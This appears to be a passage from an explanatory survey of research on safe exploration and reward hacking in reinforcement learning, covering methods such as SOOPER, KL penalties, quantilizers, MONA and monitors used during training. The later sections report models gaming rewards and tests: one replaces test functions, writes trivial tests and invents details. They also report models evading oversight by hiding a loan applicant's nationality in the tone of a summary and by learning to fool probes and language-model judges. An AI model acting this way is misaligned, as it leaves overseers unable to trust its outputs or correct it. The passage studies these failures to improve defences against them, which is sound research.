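### Tests in simulation and on a race car

In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained cautious policies under altered physics, such as a different pole length or amount of friction, and then continued training under the true physics. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy, and with two standard constrained methods, CRPO and a primal-dual Lagrangian method. All the methods started from the same cautious policy, and the researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds. In every task, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit and matched or beat the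 final reward of every other method that also stayed within it.

Another experiment measured how much the cautious policy helps beyond keeping the agent safe. The researchers halved the radius of the goal in a Safety Gym task, from 0.3 to 0.15, which made it harder to find. Agents that began with an untrained policy did not learn the task within 200 episodes, even when they had a safe fallback. An agent that started from the cautious policy and braked in dangerous situations stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

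The researchers then trained a real remote-controlled race car, which chose its actions 60 times a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them, despite delays in its controls and position tracking. They had trained the cautious policy in a simulator. Across five repeats, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as that policy by the end of training, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. SOOPER also improved safely when the researchers replaced the simulator-trained policy with one trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

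This is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator. But the car had only one small course to learn, and the harm the limit covered was easy to define and measure.

### Slowing down before the limit

Ni and Kamgarpour study a method that needs neither a world model nor a separate fallback policy. It adds a term called a log barrier to the reward:

B = J_r + η · log(m),

where J_r is the expected reward, m is the margin between the policy's expected cost and the limit, and η sets the strength of the barrier. With several constraints, the formula adds one such term for each. The logarithm falls without bound as m approaches zero, so a policy close to the limit gains little from any change that would bring it closer.

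For small changes, each extra unit of cost counts as η/m units of lost reward. With η = 0.1, this penalty is 0.1 at a margin of m = 1, 1 at m = 0.1, and 10 at m = 0.01. The penalty therefore rises before the agent reaches the limit, whereas a Lagrange multiplier typically rises after the agent crosses it. The agent must start with a policy inside the limit, because the logarithm of a negative margin is undefined. Each update must also be small enough to keep the policy from crossing the limit.

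The algorithm estimates the margin and the direction of each update from real episodes. Ni and Kamgarpour proved that, under certain conditions on the policy network, every policy during training meets the limit with high probability and the last one is close to the best that the network can represent. The number of samples needed to come within ε of that best policy grows roughly as ε⁻⁶, versus ε⁻⁴ for a comparable method whose violations only average out to zero. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes about a million times as many samples, versus 10,000 times for the less strict method.

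Wendl and colleagues argue that such methods often neglect exploration, because they keep each update safe without seeking out the most informative data. SOOPER outperformed a log-barrier method in their simulated tasks.

### Learning only from safe data

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) is designed to train an agent without it ever visiting an unsafe state. A separate behavior policy collects all the data and stays within a known safe set. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to learn which ones work best. Engineers can build it from an existing controller or from recorded safe behavior.

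The agent learns a value Q for each action, an estimate of the reward that will follow. Since it never sees an accident, it has no evidence that an untried action is bad, and a neural network may give that action a high value by mistake. Lim and colleagues therefore weight each action by how often the behavior policy would take it. The final policy chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

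π_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

where π_b is the behavior policy, with a little probability added for every action, and λ controls how strongly the agent stays close to it. The table shows a made-up case in which the untried action has the highest value only because the network overestimates it.

| Action | Probability under behavior policy | Q | Final probability, λ = 0.5 | Final probability, λ = 0.2 |
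|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70% | 1 | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| Fast | 29.9% | 2 | 74.5% | 66.1% |
| Untried | 0.1% | 3 | 1.8% | 32.8% |

With λ at 0.5, the agent learns to prefer the fast action and rarely takes the untried one. With λ at 0.2, the mistaken value outweighs most of the caution. The method discourages unfamiliar actions but doesn't forbid them, so safe training data don't guarantee a safe finished policy.

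Lim and colleagues tested the method on two simple problems. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of 16 squares with holes in the ice. The method learned faster than ordinary Q-learning from the same safe data, and gave lower values to squares near the holes. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The method reached the best possible score in the versions with a fixed set of actions. Among policies with that score, its policies tilted the pole least.

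Lim and colleagues' method did poorly in the version with continuous actions and only recorded data, where its estimate of the behavior policy was inaccurate. Some competing methods did better there by extrapolating beyond the data. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the data may keep their method from finding the best strategies. They also assume that the behavior policy is safe, and in practice they allow a small probability of unsafe states.

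### Discoveries beyond the safe set

In the one-dimensional example, the agent stopped at position 4. Suppose the margin is negative between 4 and 6 but rises to 3 at position 9, where the best result lies. The agent will never test position 9, since none of its measurements can show that it is safe. Sui and colleagues note that no safe algorithm can find the best option overall in such a problem, and they compare SafeOpt only with the best option it can reach safely.

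AlphaGo's search could eventually try a move with a prior probability of one in 10,000, because a bad result wasted only computing time. A strictly safe agent gives every uncertified option a probability of zero, so it never tries one, however long it explores. This excludes undiscovered good options along with dangerous ones, and the most original strategies are often the least like anything the agent has tested.

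Such gaps occur in practice. *GoSafe* (2021) notes that robots can have several separate regions of safe policies, and that SafeOpt explores only those connected to its starting policy. The paper proposes watching the robot during each trial and intervening when danger is imminent, so that it can try a policy from a separate region without first proving that the whole trial will be safe. The paper gives conditions under which this finds the best safe policy overall, and supports the method with hardware experiments. But the method requires someone or something that can stop the harm in time, which is easier with a robot that is starting to tip over than with an agent that publishes a confidential file.

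More generally, the safe set grows as the agent learns, so more data can make available options that only uncertainty had ruled out, such as the shortcut. SOOPER's guarantee goes further than SafeOpt's in this respect because it compares the agent with the best policy within the true limit, including policies the agent could not certify at first, but it depends on stronger assumptions about the cautious policy and the environment.

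Agents can also direct safe exploration toward a goal. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) describes an algorithm that chooses its goal from an optimistic set, which excludes only places that the agent has proved unsafe. The agent moves to the known safe place closest to the goal, gathers data there, and stops exploring once it has achieved its objective. It therefore avoids checking the safety of places the task doesn't require. But if the agent finds that no safe path leads to the goal and back, it chooses another goal, so it misses any discovery that lacks such a path.

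People can sometimes help by supplying outside knowledge. If doctors learned from another study that the option at position 9 was safe, they could try it directly, because a patient does not have to pass through the options in between. A rover would still need a safe path across the gap.

### Safe behavior under a flawed reward

Wendl and colleagues write that separating reward from cost prevents agents from gaining reward through harmful behavior. This is true only of harm that the cost measures. A cost for collisions and fires could have stopped the CoastRunners boat from crashing in the lagoon, but the boat could still have circled there and collected points without crashing.

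The race car had no such loop to exploit because its designers rewarded it for getting closer to the goal and subtracted the same amount when it moved away, so driving back and forth earned nothing. SOOPER would not have prevented such a loop if the reward had allowed one.

Better exploration can make a flawed reward more dangerous. Under the assumptions of its theorem, SOOPER approaches the highest reward available within the cost limit. If an exploit earns that reward without adding to the measured cost, the agent's performance will therefore approach that of the exploit.

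## Correlated proxies and MONA: staying near what people do or approve

SOOPER's cautious policy limits only measured harm. Other methods limit novelty by keeping an agent close to what people do or approve of. Staying close to human play would probably have kept the CoastRunners boat out of the lagoon, but it might also have ruled out AlphaGo's move 37.

### What an unusual action costs

The most common method is a penalty for departing from a reference policy, a trusted policy that often imitates people. Developers use it when they train language models on human preferences. The reference is then usually an earlier version of the model, which learned to imitate human writing. The agent maximizes

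J_proxy(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the agent's policy π differs from the reference policy π_ref. For a single decision, it is the sum over all actions a of

π(a) · ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)).

Suppose the reference policy chooses an action once in 10,000 times and the agent learns to choose it every time. The divergence is then ln 10,000, or about 9.2. With β = 0.1, the agent must gain at least 0.92 in reward to offset the penalty. The penalty depends only on the two policies' probabilities, so it is the same whether the action is a brilliant strategy or an exploit.

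An exploit made of ordinary actions can incur a smaller total penalty than one brilliant action. The penalty adds up over steps, but an action with a reference probability of one half adds only 0.69, so an exploit that takes ten such steps has a total penalty of 6.9. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that distance from the reference policy is not directly connected to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. They add that designers will struggle to choose the right penalty strength if they can't tell when the agent is exploiting the reward.

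Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a related proposal, limits how much more likely any action can become than it is under the reference policy. It ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward, then samples one from the top share q, in proportion to the reference probabilities. If q is 1 percent, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. An exploit with a reference probability of one in 10,000 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of being chosen.

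Quantilizers are appealing because designers don't need to know which actions are harmful. If the reference policy causes an expected harm of h, the quantilizer causes at most h/q. But a disaster that people cause once in a million times could happen once in 10,000, and the 1 percent limit on the exploit also applies to a brilliant action. Farquhar and colleagues also note that q and a suitable reference distribution are hard to choose.

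### When the reference only imitates people

These methods work best if the reference policy avoids whatever people would avoid. In practice, the reference is usually a model that predicts what people would do, and its predictions are least certain in unfamiliar situations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent can exploit this uncertainty.

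Suppose people would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a 1 percent chance because its training data doesn't show people in that situation. An agent that always takes the action receives a penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6. The penalty would be infinite if designers could compare the agent with the people themselves.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about an idealized imitator. The imitator considers every computer program that could describe how people behave, and gives shorter programs more weight. One program might describe people who act normally until some event first happens, and then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Until then, this program predicts human behavior as well as an accurate one does, so no amount of earlier data can shift the imitator's weight toward the accurate one.

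If the strange program is 20 bits longer than the accurate one, it keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) of the accurate program's weight. If an agent waits for the event and then maximizes its reward, the total penalty for everything it does afterward is at most 20 · ln 2, or about 13.9. That is only about one and a half times the penalty for a single one-in-10,000 action. The figure of 20 bits is made up, but the true number depends on how simple the event and the goal are, not on how well the people behaved.

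More data would help because fewer simple events would be unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No computer could run the idealized imitator, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to real models. To look for a similar effect, the researchers trained a language model with a penalty for departing from its original version, Mixtral. The original model tended to give simple behaviors some probability, which kept the penalty for them low, and the trained model learned to use them. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but they had no practical version to test.

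### A definition of reward hacking based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also use a reference policy, both to define reward hacking and to prevent it. They assume that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the behavior they have in mind. A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if their correlation is r > 0 across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking happens when an agent optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

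In the floor-cleaning example, the reference policy is ordinary human cleaning. When people clean, a photograph without dirt usually means a clean floor, so the correlation is high. People don't cover the camera, so that case doesn't affect the correlation. A robot that learns to cover the camera is behaving in a way for which the proxy is unreliable, and the floor ends up dirtier than if a person had cleaned it.

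This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which almost every proxy is hackable. The newer definition counts only results worse than the reference policy's, so exploiting the score while still doing slightly better than the reference would not count as reward hacking.

### Penalizing situations instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that comparing actions isn't enough, because small differences in actions can lead to very different situations. In one simulation, an agent gives insulin to patients with diabetes and earns a proxy reward that puts too much weight on saving money. The agent can give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step and still leave patients with blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

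As a simplified example of how this happens, suppose the reference policy has a 1 percent chance of leaving a safe region at each step, and the agent has a 2 percent chance. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.004 per step. After 50 steps, the chance of having left the region is 39.5 percent for the reference policy and 63.6 percent for the agent. The researchers prove that a broad class of penalties on actions, including KL, can't guarantee an improvement in true reward.

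They instead compare how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there, which they call its occupancy measure. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which punishes rare behavior more heavily. It is the average, over the agent's behavior, of

(agent's frequency / reference frequency) − 1.

For a single decision in which the agent always takes a one-in-10,000 action, χ² is 9,999, and the penalty uses its square root, about 100. For a one-in-a-million action, the square root rises to about 1,000, while the KL divergence rises only from 9.2 to 13.8.

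Laidlaw and colleagues use χ² to prove a lower bound on the agent's improvement over the reference policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The formula measures each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.9 and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. If the agent reaches the same proxy gain by straying further from the reference policy, so that χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.375 and no longer guarantees any improvement. The bound applies only if the agent stays within situations and actions that occur at least occasionally under the reference policy.

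To estimate χ² during training, the researchers train a second neural network, called a discriminator, to tell the agent's behavior from the reference policy's. The training program then subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward wherever the two are easy to tell apart.

### Results in five environments

Each environment has a proxy that agents are known to exploit:

- **Traffic:** The agent controls a few cars among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true goal is short commutes. Agents learned to block on-ramps, which keeps the highway moving while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.
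- **Pandemic:** The agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- **Glucose:** The agent gives insulin, and the proxy favors saving money over patients' health.
- **Chatbot:** A small model that scores answers serves as the proxy for a larger, more reliable one.
- **Tomatoes:** In one of the gridworlds designed by Leike and colleagues, a robot waters tomatoes. It can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

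The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy only | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
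| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Agents trained only on the proxy did much worse than the reference policy in all five environments. The KL penalty prevented the worst results but brought no real improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks. The χ² penalty improved on the reference policy in all five. In the chatbot task, its advantage came only from using χ² in place of KL. A chatbot that gives one answer makes a single decision, so comparing actions is the same as comparing situations.

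Staying close to the reference policy limited improvement much more in some tasks than in others. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the χ² agents achieved about 85 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward brought. In the pandemic task, they achieved only 11 percent, perhaps because the best policies for that task are very different from the reference policy.

### The worst reward that fits the evidence

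Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength using the true reward, which real designers don't know. They also found that the discriminator had not been trained for long enough. Some agents still visited situations that never occurred under the reference policy, and training the discriminator longer greatly reduced these visits.

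Their own method assumes that the true reward could be any function with the given correlation, and trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst one. This gives a more exact bound, which raises the guaranteed gain in the first example above from 0.375 to 0.46. If designers know which features the reward depends on, such as speed and distance between cars, another version also shows which features an agent could most easily exploit.

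The new agents earned more than the earlier ones under worst-case rewards and remained competitive under the true reward. The first result is expected, since the method maximizes worst-case reward.

Both methods depend on r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Designers who learn a reward from human ratings can use a result from Laidlaw and colleagues, who prove that if the learned reward's average squared error is at most 10 percent of the true reward's variance under the reference policy, r is at least 0.9. Checking that condition requires trustworthy ratings of the reference policy's behavior, which people are more likely to understand than an agent's new strategies.

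### MONA: rewarding steps that look wise in advance

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare an agent's steps with human judgment instead of human behavior. They focus on multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward. Such exploits can be hard to recognize because each step may look harmless on its own.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for rewards that come later. The researchers' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes this credit. It trains the agent to choose the action a in situation s that maximizes

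r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a),

where r_now is the immediate reward and r_approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

Camera Dropbox, a small gridworld, shows the effect. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, it can push in two boxes.

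If the intended route takes 10 steps and the exploit takes 30, the intended route earns 0.90 and the exploit earns 1.70, so ordinary reinforcement learning favors blocking the camera. Under MONA, the push that blocks the camera earns −0.01 plus the overseer's approval. The later reward for the second box doesn't count toward that step's score, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to approve of the push.

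The researchers prove that, under MONA, an agent choosing a step has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. An agent could still stumble into a multi-step exploit if the first step happened to look good for some other reason.

### Easy tests and hidden nationalities

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in tasks with two steps. In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. This score had a tenth of the weight of the score for passing the tests.

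Suppose the model's code passes 60 percent of a thorough set of tests and all of an easy set, and both sets are correct. The total reward is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 with the thorough tests and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 with the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the whole total to the test-writing step, so it favors easy tests. MONA trains that step only on the 0.1, which is the same for both sets.

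In ten training runs with each method, ordinary reinforcement learning produced trivial tests, high scores and poor code. MONA earned lower scores, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Agents tried the exploit under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it. MONA therefore doesn't stop an agent from exploring, so it would not prevent harm from a dangerous first attempt.

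In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, yet they almost never triggered the monitor. They had learned to hide the information in the tone of the summary. One teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application said the teacher was Welsh, which called for approval, the summary described the finances favorably. When the researchers changed the nationality to English and nothing else, the summary warned of "very little disposable income." Models trained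 with MONA scored about as high as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect their performance.

The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid the information. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

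### Where approval can fail

MONA does not prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Training a chatbot on ratings of single replies already optimizes one step at a time, as MONA does, yet chatbots still learn to flatter users. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

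The overseer must also judge a step without relying on its actual results. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The exploit returned because the agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its writing. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the final outcome and rewards each step based on it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

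MONA removes the incentive for multi-step exploits, but it does not remove tendencies the model already has, so even a well-trained model may pursue an exploit.

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, but most designers don't have such a policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this calculation with simple models that learned to predict whether a step belonged to intended or exploitative behavior. The first two rows of the table come from data that Google DeepMind released, and the last comes from Heath's own training.

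| Training method | Exploited the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with approval from a known good policy | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last result is weak evidence about safety. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each setup once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to exploit anything. Longer training could produce either the intended behavior or the exploit.

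### What would have happened to move 37?

AlphaGo paid no penalty for choosing an unlikely move. To see what a KL penalty would have done, take the earlier example of move A, with a human probability of 0.4 and an average result of 0.10, and move B, with 0.0001 and 0.30. With a KL penalty, the best policy chooses each move in proportion to

π_ref(a) · exp(Q(a)/β),

where Q(a) is the move's average result. The table considers only these two moves.

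| Penalty strength β | Chance of playing B |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 1.3% |
| 0.02 | 85% |
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% |

A weak penalty would have allowed move 37, but it would also have allowed an exploit that was just as rare and raised the proxy reward as much. A quantilizer with q at 1 percent would have played the move at most 1 time in 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues' method accounts for how much the designers trust the reward. In Go, the reward for winning is the true reward, so r is 1 and the penalty disappears. But slight doubt about the reward would rule the move out. If the move is treated as a single decision, the square root of χ² is about 100. If it also improves the proxy by two standard deviations, r must be above 0.9998 for the formula to guarantee any improvement in the true reward. If the move never occurred under the reference policy, the formula could not guarantee an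 improvement.

Under MONA, the moves an agent learns depend on who approves them. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the method would have made AlphaGo's move 37 "difficult, if not impossible," because people did not foresee its benefits. An overseer could consult a stronger predictor, such as another Go program, but would have to trust a judgment that people can't check.

An agent trained with MONA can still do better than people, because recognizing a good step is often easier than thinking of one. The researchers prove that if approval correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each step, the agent does at least as well as the expert. They accept that the agent will miss good strategies that nobody can understand in advance. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes they consider limited enough for developers to detect and correct.

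What people approve of can also change. An overseer today might approve move 37, but in 2016 an agent trained with MONA probably wouldn't have learned to play it until someone else had discovered it.

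## Monitors during training: can exploits be caught as they are learned?

Penalties for departing from human behavior can discourage an original strategy as much as an exploit. A monitor, which is a model or classifier that inspects what the agent does and flags suspected exploits, could be more selective. Developers could then penalize the suspected exploits and leave other new behavior alone. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone may lack information about correctness, which a monitor can add. But the monitor has to stay accurate once the agent earns more reward by evading it.

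### Sudden drops in true performance

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards. The tasks were traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. In five of the nine, more capable agents achieved less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

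One of the sudden drops occurred in a simulation of merging traffic, where the exploit was the same one Laidlaw and colleagues observed. Small networks merged their cars and slowed the others slightly. Only larger networks blocked the ramp, which raised the average speed. A developer who tested only small networks would have had little warning of the exploit.

Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even in trained agents that were exploiting the proxy, so a good correlation did not prevent these failures. Greater ability was not always harmful. In Riverraid, agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible flew better with larger networks, and their game scores rose.

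The researchers then tested whether detectors could distinguish bad policies from acceptable ones without access to the true reward. Each detector compared a policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy in the same situations. The table shows results for two detectors, one using the average difference over an episode and the other the range of differences. Each percentage is the chance that a detector gives a bad policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

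| Task and flaw in the proxy | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the ramp | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector Pan and colleagues tried did poorly on at least one task, and a developer would not know in advance which one to trust. The samples were small, at 10 to 23 policies per task. The detectors were tested on finished policies. Pan and colleagues suggested using detectors during training to remove unwanted behavior, but warned that the agent would then learn to evade them.

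### Three tasks with loopholes

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an openly available language model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks that each had a loophole.

| Task | Intended goal | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve programming problems | Replace the function that runs the tests |
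| Medical chat | Give the same advice as a physician | Agree with a patient's mistaken suggestion, which earns half the full reward |
| Biography | Write an accurate and detailed paragraph | Invent details, because the reward counts detail twice |

The model found these exploits without instructions or examples. Training used GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step. It lasted 400 steps, or 200 for biographies. The researchers repeated every condition with ten random seeds because exploits appear earlier in some runs than in others. *Steering RL Training*, the same researchers' earlier study of the coding task, found that exploits took over every unmonitored run within about 80 to 100 steps.

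The experiments included two kinds of monitor. One was an activation probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe used for coding tasks was trained on examples of deception and flattery from unrelated tasks, since developers usually don't know beforehand which exploit will appear. The other monitor was a language-model judge that rated each answer from 0 to 10 for signs of cheating. At first the judge was Qwen3 235B, which is much larger than the model being trained. Its instructions described cheating in general but didn't mention the loophole. In the standard coding setup, a flagged answer lost 3 points, as much as a correct solution earned.

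### How often exploits survived

Wong and colleagues counted a coding run as a failure if exploits outnumbered correct answers or the model's rate of correct answers fell below half its original level.

| Treatment in the coding task | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No monitor | All 10 runs failed |
| Probe trained on unrelated tasks, with a penalty | Most runs failed |
| Qwen3 235B judge, with a penalty | Most runs failed |
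| Perfect labels, with exploits dropped from training | 4 of 10 runs failed |
| Probe trained on exploits from earlier runs, with a penalty, when repeating those same runs | None of 3 runs failed |

The experiment in the last row used somewhat easier problems. Its probe also suppressed exploits in seven new runs, but in those runs the model's internal activity shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores. Developers of large models can seldom afford to run the same training twice to build such a probe.

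The failures under perfect labels came from the definition of an exploit. An answer was labeled an exploit only if it replaced the test function and would have failed the real tests. An answer that replaced the function but solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward. The model therefore kept learning to replace the function, even though no answer labeled an exploit contributed to an update.

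Models learned to evade both kinds of monitor, although they received only the penalty and never saw how the monitor worked. Evasion of one judge partly carried over to others. In three runs against the Qwen3 235B judge, its accuracy dropped by 43 percent, and that of three judges not used in training dropped by 30 to 34 percent. A second judge held in reserve is therefore only a partly independent check.

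### Why random errors do less damage

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels, so that they could separate the effect of accuracy from that of evasion. Simulated monitors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

Part of the explanation is what each behavior earns. In the coding task, an answer gets 0.5 for code that runs and 3 for passing the tests, so an exploit earns 3.5 before any penalty. Let d be the share of exploits that the monitor catches, f the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake, and s the share of honest attempts that succeed. The average rewards are

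exploit: 3.5 − 3d
honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3f.

Honest work earns more reward than exploiting when d − f is greater than 1 − s. When exploits began to spread, about 35 percent of honest attempts succeeded, so d − f had to exceed 0.65. The first row below is Wong and colleagues' comparison, and the others apply the same arithmetic to their other monitors, using the real monitors' error rates before training.

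| Monitor | Exploits caught | Honest answers flagged | Exploit earns | Honest attempt earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe trained on unrelated tasks | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe made exploits the better choice from the start. The judge left the two choices almost equal, so a small loss of accuracy was enough to favor exploits.

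Systematic errors cause that loss. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of exploits in one form and 10 percent of those in another, and 70 percent of early exploits take the first form. The judge then catches 66 percent overall. The first form earns an average reward of 0.80 and the second earns 3.20, so training makes the second form more common and the judge's detection rate falls toward 10 percent. If the judge's errors were random, it would catch 66 percent of each form, both would earn 1.52, and the model would gain nothing by switching.

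Exploits also earned more reward than honest work under the simulated 70 percent monitor. It may have still done at least as well as the real monitors because its detection rate could not fall.

A judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well the trained model performed. On a fixed set of answers, GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, was 85.2 percent accurate, and Qwen3 235B was 85.7 percent accurate. But the model trained with GLM 5.1 as judge solved 19.4 percent of test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for the model trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before scoring made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

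### Why a bigger penalty is not enough

Wong and colleagues tried penalty weights from half to twice the reward for a correct solution, and stronger penalties prevented more exploits, as the arithmetic above suggests. But when they combined the largest weight with a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40 percent of runs collapsed. In those runs, the model stopped solving problems and gave useless answers that the probe did not flag.

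GRPO's scaling helps explain the collapse. Suppose a group contains one correct answer with a reward of 3.5, two wrong answers with rewards of 0.5 each, and one exploit that the monitor catches. The table shows how strongly training would reinforce or discourage each response.

| Penalty | Correct answer | Wrong answers | Caught exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 6 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
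| 30 | +0.74 | +0.49 | −1.72 |

The exploit's score can't fall below −1.73 however large the penalty, while the score gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 2.31 to 0.25. The model therefore learns mainly to avoid the monitor. *TAP* (2026) describes a related problem in agents that should check before taking a risky action. In groups where nothing goes wrong, no penalty applies, and training keeps favoring agents that skip the check.

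### Why easier problems help

Wong and colleagues also trained the model on easier coding problems. Before training, it solved about 49 percent of these, compared with about 20 percent of the standard problems. With the easier problems, the share of unmonitored runs that failed dropped from 100 to 60 percent, and exploits took over about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training hardly changed these results, so the lower failure rate was not simply due to training ending before the exploits appeared.

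As with the floor-cleaning robot, an exploit stands out less when more honest attempts succeed. Suppose no monitor is active and one of 16 attempts is an exploit that earns as much as a correct answer. GRPO gives the exploit a score of +3.87 if none of the other attempts is correct, +1.73 if three are correct, and +1.00 if seven are correct. Training also reinforces each correct answer as strongly as the exploit. When a monitor is active, it can be less accurate if honest attempts succeed more often. If 60 percent of them succeed, d − f has to exceed only 0.40.

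*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly or conceal its cheating. In one example, the training monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 10 percent of concealed cheating. After developers introduce a penalty, honest work prevails on tasks the agent can solve and concealed cheating on tasks it can't.

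The paper also considers rewarding the agent for reporting that a task is unsolvable. In the example, honest reporting is the agent's best option if the reward for it is more than 0.87, or more than 0.70 with three independent monitors. The example assumes that the agent knows which tasks it can solve, which real models often don't.

### Improved monitors in the other tasks

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to medical chat and biographies. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more exploits, replaced the hardest problems, and used a more capable judge. When the monitors were probes, they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, which reduced the training pressure on the model to change its internal activity.

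In medical chat, both improved monitors lowered the exploit rate to that of a model trained without the loophole. The biography results were mixed. In the table, a detail score of 1 means a paragraph has at least 15 checkable claims.

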